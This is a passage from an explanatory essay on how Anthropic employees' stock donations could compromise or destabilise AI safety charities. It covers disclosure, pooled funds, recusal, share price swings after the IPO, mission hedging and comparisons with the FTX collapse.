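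Naming donors also drives some of them away, including employees who fear retaliation. A group could instead publish the total it receives from each company's staff. Readers could then see, for example, that Anthropic employees supplied 15% of the group's income without learning who gave.

The main weakness of disclosure is that it doesn't remove the incentive to favor donors. If a group's director is softening criticism to please Anthropic's employees, she can keep doing so after naming them as donors. Readers then have to guess how much to discount what she publishes, and they may discount honest work just as heavily.

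### Putting a fund between donor and recipient

An employee can give to a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. If the managers don't pass on donors' names or wishes, a research group can't tailor its work to a particular donor, and the donor can't punish the group by withdrawing a gift. The fund can strengthen this protection by promising money for several years at once. But donors give up control, and the field relies more on a few managers' opinions.

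The protection is weaker if most of the fund's money comes from one company. Even without donors' names, a research group can work out that a fund made up mostly of Anthropic stock would lose value if Anthropic did badly. The fund's managers also want their donors to give again next year, so the pressure may fall on them instead.

Pooled funds also make it harder to refuse money from AI company staff. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters, and Transformer expects Longview to receive money from Anthropic employees. Some of an employee's gift to such a fund could reach METR even if she didn't ask for any particular grant. A fund could prevent this by funding groups that review AI companies from a separate account that accepts no money from AI company staff.

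### Keeping people with conflicts off the work

Recusal means that someone with a conflict steps aside from a decision. For example, Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. The reporter may still write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article must disclose the conflict. Staff also may not own shares in the companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI.

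An evaluation organization could apply the same rule to researchers whose partners hold Anthropic stock. This would slightly reduce flexibility in a team of 50, but in a team of five, the only person who understands the test might have to recuse themselves.

Disclosure rules have to define which relationships count. Transformer's rule covers romantic and financial ties but not friendships. This is practical, because reporters need sources and few people could list all their friends. But friendships and shared houses are a large part of what Karnofsky meant when he described his colleagues as socially integrated into the safety community.

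Recusal can't resolve a conflict of interest that everyone in a group shares. If Anthropic's employees supply a third of the group's budget, every researcher's salary depends partly on them.

### Selling donated shares, or keeping them

Most research groups will never own Anthropic stock, because donor-advised funds will sell it and send them cash. Groups that receive shares directly can adopt a rule to sell them as soon as they are allowed to. After selling, a group no longer has a stake in the price of those shares and can spend the money.

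A charity that has to sell donated stock gives up any later gain. One that sold Anthropic stock in early 2025 would have missed nearly all of the stock's rise before the IPO. The rule can also be impossible to follow during a lock-up, and it does not address next year's gifts.

A charity that keeps donated shares in an AI company has a financial interest in that company. Suppose a group with a $5 million annual budget holds $2 million of Anthropic stock. A new law that halved Anthropic's value would cost the group $1 million, a fifth of its annual budget. The group might be studying whether to recommend that law. Under Anthropic's policy, it also couldn't review the company's risk reports. Epoch AI's diversified portfolio includes investments in AI and chip companies, so it would have to check for Anthropic shares before taking on such a review.

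Shareholders can normally vote on how a company is run, but charities that hold Anthropic stock may get little or no say. The shares that Anthropic uses for its match carry no votes, and the two charities whose contracts Rijo found in the IPO filing can't take back the votes they gave Dario Amodei. These contracts, called proxies, are probably meant to stop gifts of stock from moving votes away from the company's leaders, though some charities may also prefer to stay out of shareholder disputes.

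As Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the proxies make little difference to who controls Anthropic, since nobody can outvote the co-founders' special share. They matter more to the charities, which can gain or lose money with Anthropic but can't use the shares to vote for safer conduct, even as a protest. If the charities come to disagree with how Amodei runs the company, they can speak publicly or, once any lock-up ends, sell.

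## What happens when donors' wealth rises and falls with AI

A research group that refuses to let donors influence its work can still lose its funding when the donors' shares fall. Many of Anthropic's employees hold most of their wealth in the company's stock, so a bad year for Anthropic could shrink all their gifts at once. Their wealth also grows when AI does well, which may be when AI safety groups most need money. Some people see that as a reason for donors to keep their shares.

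### How one fall affects a donor several times over

Suppose an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 has pledged shares worth $2 million at the IPO price and kept another $2 million for herself. With the company's match, her charities expect $8 million. If the share price falls by 75%, they can expect $2 million, and her own shares are worth $500,000. Anthropic may also be cutting jobs by then, so she may need her savings to live on and be unable to make up the gift. The same fall would hardly affect the donations of a hospital programmer who gives a tenth of his salary.

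Having thousands of these donors protects a charity if one stops giving, but a collapse in the stock they hold would make them all poorer at once. Some of the field's largest funders share this risk. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Single stocks are risky even without a crash in AI. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 US stocks going back to 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. 4% of the companies produced the whole market's net gain. Most of the companies he studied were far smaller than Anthropic, and large companies tend to be safer, but Anthropic has also grown unusually fast. Before the IPO, one investor guessed that its stock was three to five times as risky as a broad index fund.

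Staff can't avoid all of this risk, because the lock-up stops most of them from selling until spring 2027. But some of it was their choice, since they could have sold up to $6 billion of stock in the early 2026 tender offer and reportedly sold about $5 billion. The limit of $10 million per person may explain part of the gap. Those who kept their shares did very well, since the company's value roughly quadrupled between that sale and the IPO.

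### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Suppose a supporter has promised a research group 20,000 Anthropic shares, including the match, and the group pays $200,000 a year per researcher. The table shows how many researchers the gift would have paid for at different share prices.

| When | Share price | Value of 20,000 shares | Researchers for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.66 million | 8 |
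| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.23 million | 11 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.94 million | 9 |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $1.78 million | 8 |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $1.75 million | 8 |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.64 million | 8 |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $2.42 million | 12 |

The prices up to 23 November come from Canelakes. On 24 November the stock fell as low as $75.61 before closing below the IPO price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). It then rose quickly, by 15.86% on 30 November alone (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). The 3 December price comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

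If the group's director had hired 11 people based on the price of the first trade, she would have been about $560,000 short three trading days later, or nearly three salaries. By early December she could have afforded 12 people. She had no good reason to rely on any of these prices, because the donor probably can't sell the shares until spring.

Hiring too many people usually does more harm than hiring too few. A group that waits loses some months of work, while one that has to dismiss researchers loses their unfinished projects and some of its reputation as an employer. The director could hire four people now and the rest after the donor's fund has sold the shares. Or she could ask the donor to promise a fixed dollar amount, such as $1.5 million, and to transfer more shares if the price falls. This would shift more of the risk to the donor, but only while she had enough shares left to transfer.

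Employees' pledges and the match total about 800 million shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $800 million. That is more than AI safety groups received from all their funders in 2025.

Some of these moves had little to do with the prospects of AI. Index funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 may have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock when it joins the index on 21 December, according to an estimate in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

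Anthropic's stock has not simply followed other technology shares either, although Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reports that investors widely treat it as a proxy for AI stocks. On 23 November it fell while the Nasdaq rose about 6%. Two days later it rose while shares in AI hardware suppliers fell, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). On 4 December it gained another 4.1%, to about $126, while an index of chip stocks lost 6.4%, according to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), an AI-written item on a Chinese finance site.

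An Nvidia engineer and an Anthropic engineer may lose wealth on different days, which is somewhat reassuring. But a few days of trading can't show what would happen over a year in which customers stopped paying for AI, when both engineers would probably lose a lot.

### The argument for holding what you oppose

The best-known argument for keeping such shares comes from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, who was writing about industries such as tobacco and oil. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2015) asks how a foundation should invest in companies whose business it exists to fight. Some foundations refuse to own such companies, and others ignore the conflict and look for the best return. Roth Tran proposed that a foundation might do better to buy more of the stock than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she called mission hedging.

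Suppose a foundation that fights lung cancer owns tobacco stock. If smoking increases, the stock probably rises, so the foundation has more money when more people need its help. If smoking collapses, the foundation loses money but also needs less. AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019), based on an interview with Roth Tran, compares this to an insurance policy.

In her model, a foundation first divides its money among investments. Some event then changes both their returns and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. The benefit of moving a little money into the objectionable stock, per dollar of endowment, is:

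benefit = E[*V*] × E[*R*] + Cov(*V*, *R*)

*V* is the good that one extra dollar would do, and *R* is the stock's return minus the return on whatever the foundation would otherwise have bought. E is the average over possible futures, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if *V* and *R* tend to be high together. The first part of the formula is the ordinary reason to want a higher return. The second part is the gain from having money when it does the most good. If both investments have the same average return, only the second part matters.

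Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when there is more harm. Each additional unit of damage may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. An advertisement that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people if there are more smokers.

A fuller version of the model includes the drawbacks of owning objectionable shares. Donors may give less to the foundation, the purchase may help the company, and the foundation's managers may hate owning the shares. Roth Tran thought the loss of donations would rarely matter, since 64% of US foundations received no donations in 2011. It could matter a lot to an AI safety charity that depends on donations. She also doubted that one foundation's purchases would change how a large company behaves. She recommended the strategy only to foundations with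 a specific cause, not to institutions such as universities.

AI safety looks like such a cause. If AI advances faster than people expected, researchers have less time to make it safe, and AI stocks will probably have risen. One writer who extended Roth Tran's idea to other causes considered AI safety one of its two most promising uses.

Money doesn't always do a lot of good in a dangerous world. If AI advanced so fast that no new research could finish in time, the danger would be extreme, but an extra dollar might achieve almost nothing. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues that investors should therefore care about how much good a dollar does, not how bad things are. If a dollar does the most good in futures that are already going well, investing to have more money in those futures makes good outcomes better and bad ones slightly worse. The post calls this "mission leveraging".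 It can still do more good on average, but it doesn't insure against bad outcomes.

### When every donor is rich at the same time

Roth Tran's model has only one foundation, and most of a cancer charity's other supporters don't own tobacco stock. But many AI safety donors own AI stock. When its price soars, they can all afford to give more, so the best projects get funding quickly and an extra dollar goes to something less useful. When the price crashes, even very good projects may run out of money.

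If average returns are equal, a donor should hold more AI stock only if a dollar does more good in futures where the stock does well, after accounting for everyone else's money.

Here is a simple example with two equally likely futures.

| | AI boom | AI bust |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of AI stock becomes | $300 | $20 |
| $100 in a safe asset becomes | $160 | $160 |
| Total held by AI safety donors | $3,000 million | $500 million |

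Both investments are worth $160 on average, so neither has an advantage in returns. Suppose the good done by a dollar equals the need for AI safety work divided by the field's total wealth. AI stock is the better choice if:

300 × (boom need ÷ 3,000) + 20 × (bust need ÷ 500) > 160 × (boom need ÷ 3,000) + 160 × (bust need ÷ 500)

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left leaves a gain of $140 in the boom and a loss of $140 in the bust. The condition becomes:

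boom need ÷ 3,000 > bust need ÷ 500

So the need in the boom must be more than six times the need in the bust. In the next table, one unit of good is the good that a dollar does in the bust.

| Need in the boom, compared with the bust | Good done by a dollar in the boom | Average good from $100 in AI stock | Average good from $100 in the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.17 | 35 | 93 |
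| 3 times as great | 0.5 | 85 | 120 |
| 6 times as great | 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 times as great | 2 | 310 | 240 |

Even if the need for donations triples in a boom, a donor does more good by holding the safe asset than AI stock, because the boom also makes the other donors six times as rich. A donor who considered only the need would choose AI stock instead.

The threshold of six depends on the example's assumptions. It would fall to two if other donors diversified so that the field held $1,500 million in the boom and $750 million in the bust. If AI stock instead had a better return, turning $100 into $400 in the boom, the need would have to be only 3.5 times as great. One donor's best investment therefore depends on what the others own, and the case for AI stock is weakest when nearly all of them hold it.

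If the value of extra research is inversely proportional to the time left before AI transforms the world, a boom would make the need more than six times as great only by cutting that time to less than a sixth, for example from 18 years to under three. People who expect very rapid progress might find that plausible.

The example also assumes that a bust makes AI less dangerous, which could be wrong for Anthropic's shares in particular. They might crash because a less careful rival had overtaken the company, and AI safety groups would then have much less money when their work was needed more.

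### How well AI stocks track AI progress

A hedge also has to rise when AI progress speeds up, and the evidence that semiconductor stocks do so is poor. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, a 2022 essay, compared returns on these stocks with improvements in AI models' scores on standard tests. The correlation was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means two things move in perfect step and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was about the same, at 0.15. Semiconductor stocks tracked growth in the computing power used to train models somewhat better, at 0.33.

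The essay guesses that a simple portfolio of AI stocks would have a 0.3 correlation with AI progress at best. Under most of the assumptions tested, investing the next dollar in such a portfolio did less good than investing it in a diversified one and borrowing to increase the returns. In an alternative model, where donors' money keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, no reasonable assumptions favoured hedging with AI stocks.

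These results deserve some weight but are dated. In 2022 investors couldn't buy a large listed company whose value depended almost entirely on AI models, and the essay's writer complained that AI was only a small part of Google's business. Anthropic's stock may track AI progress more closely, but its price also depends on competition, lawsuits and index funds, as its first weeks of trading suggest. The writer also admitted to more or less making up the formulas for how much good money does, and different formulas could reverse the conclusion.

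### Should donors sell their Anthropic shares?

In 2026, before the IPO, a writer on a forum popular with AI safety researchers argued that donors should sell most of their Anthropic stock as soon as they could. The writer claimed that other investments could earn more, mostly through leverage (investing borrowed money). The writer also argued that AI safety donors as a group already owned too much Anthropic stock, so a dollar would do less good in the futures where Anthropic did best.

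The writer thought the higher returns mattered about five times as much as the concentration. The claim about returns is harder to defend, and some of the writer's own collaborators disputed it. When a reader asked which investments would do better, the writer named some AI-focused hedge funds and bets on chip stocks but admitted being unable to persuade anyone. Another post's writer claimed that a donor who invested extremely well could multiply their share of the world's wealth 400-fold before superintelligent AI arrives, but called that number unstable. Critics replied that a small error could wipe out an investor who borrows heavily, and that the best funds may not be able to take in tens of billions of dollars.

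The two reasons can also lead to different decisions. A donor worried about concentration might sell Anthropic stock and buy a broad index fund or government bonds, while one seeking the highest return might buy other AI stocks with borrowed money, which would increase her losses in a general AI crash. In the two-state example, borrowing to buy AI stocks would make sense only if the need in a boom were great enough.

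The commenter who guessed at Anthropic's risk thought that risk settled the question. A donor who picks a less risky investment can borrow to buy more of it and end up with the same total risk, so Anthropic's expected return has to be several times as high to be as good a choice. This is a good argument for selling at least some of the stock, even for someone optimistic about the company, but it relies on a guess about risk made before the shares had a market price.

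Anthropic's success could make donations either more or less useful, according to the post's writer. A successful Anthropic might give charities better access to its models, but it might also do the easiest safety research itself and leave less for charities to fund. The writer concluded that the overall effect on investment decisions was negligible.

Large sales could also lower the share price. The writer roughly estimated, with help from Claude, that selling a tenth of the company over six months would reduce the price by about 8%. The pledged shares and their match are less than 5% of the company, so selling only those should have a smaller effect. If the co-founders also sold heavily, other investors might lose confidence.

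A donation swap with someone who has cash would reduce an employee's risk before the lock-up ends. *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* adds that her values may change before she can sell. But a swap moves the risk to the other donor, so if both support AI safety groups, the field depends on Anthropic's share price as much as before.

### What owning the stock does to the owner

Mission hedging assumes that a donor can own AI stock and still judge the danger of AI clearly. Several people who replied to the 2026 post worried more about this assumption than about returns. One thought that buying shares in large listed companies would do little to speed up AI, but that owning them gives investors "reason to root for an AI boom" and to play down the risks. If that is right, a donor who hedges against fast progress may become less willing to believe such progress is dangerous, and may then give her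 gains to other causes.

An Anthropic employee wrote about trying to live so that it would be easy to leave the company and to accept a fall in its stock, but recognised that the shares could still distort the employee's incentives. A reader asked why someone whose work included evaluating Claude's character would accept shares at all, since an honest evaluation might show that further training was unsafe and cost the evaluator a fortune.

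Another contributor replied that personal shares added little to a bias that existed anyway. Colleagues had pledged far more stock to causes the contributor also supported, so even an employee with no shares would have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The contributor didn't notice this affecting decisions at work, but that is weak evidence that it had no effect, because people are often unaware of such influences.

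Selling Anthropic stock to buy other AI stocks would do little about this problem. Selling it to buy a broad index fund would help more, although large technology companies make up a good part of most such funds.

### How this differs from FTX

Many people in AI safety remember that when FTX, a young cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022, its Future Fund never paid out many of the grants it had promised.

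Anthropic is a much sounder source of money than FTX was. Transformer points out that its value rests on a real product that earns revenue. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that this revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but the company also lost $42 billion that year. Having paying customers makes fraud on the scale of FTX far less likely, though the share price could still fall.

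Charities are also less likely to have to return the money. After FTX went bankrupt, the people managing the bankruptcy tried to recover grants to repay its creditors, which is called a clawback. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that he would not expect this to happen to gifts of shares that employees had legitimately earned, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Most of the risk with Anthropic stock therefore ends when the donor's fund sells the shares, whereas a charity funded by FTX could be asked to repay a grant long after receiving it.

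A crash would probably not end the gifts. If Anthropic's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $100 billion, the employees' pledges and matching donations would be worth about $4.4 billion instead of $66 billion. Under the middle assumptions about how quickly staff give and what they support, AI safety groups would get about $106 million a year instead of $1.6 billion. Anthropic's employees would still be one of the field's larger sources of money, but any group that had planned for the higher figure would be in serious trouble.

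The plans could be much bigger this time. A commenter in the December 2025 discussion *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wrote that the Future Fund awarded roughly $150 million to $200 million in total. In the middle case, Anthropic's staff would give AI safety groups at least eight times that much every year.

Charities could also repeat the mistake of treating pledges as income. Another commenter argued that nobody should have been expected to predict the fraud at FTX, but that charities shouldn't have relied on a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company because such companies often fail. Anthropic is older and far larger than FTX was, but most of its employees' pledged shares are still unsold. Before hiring anyone for a two-year project, a charity could ask the donor how much of the gift her fund already holds in cash.
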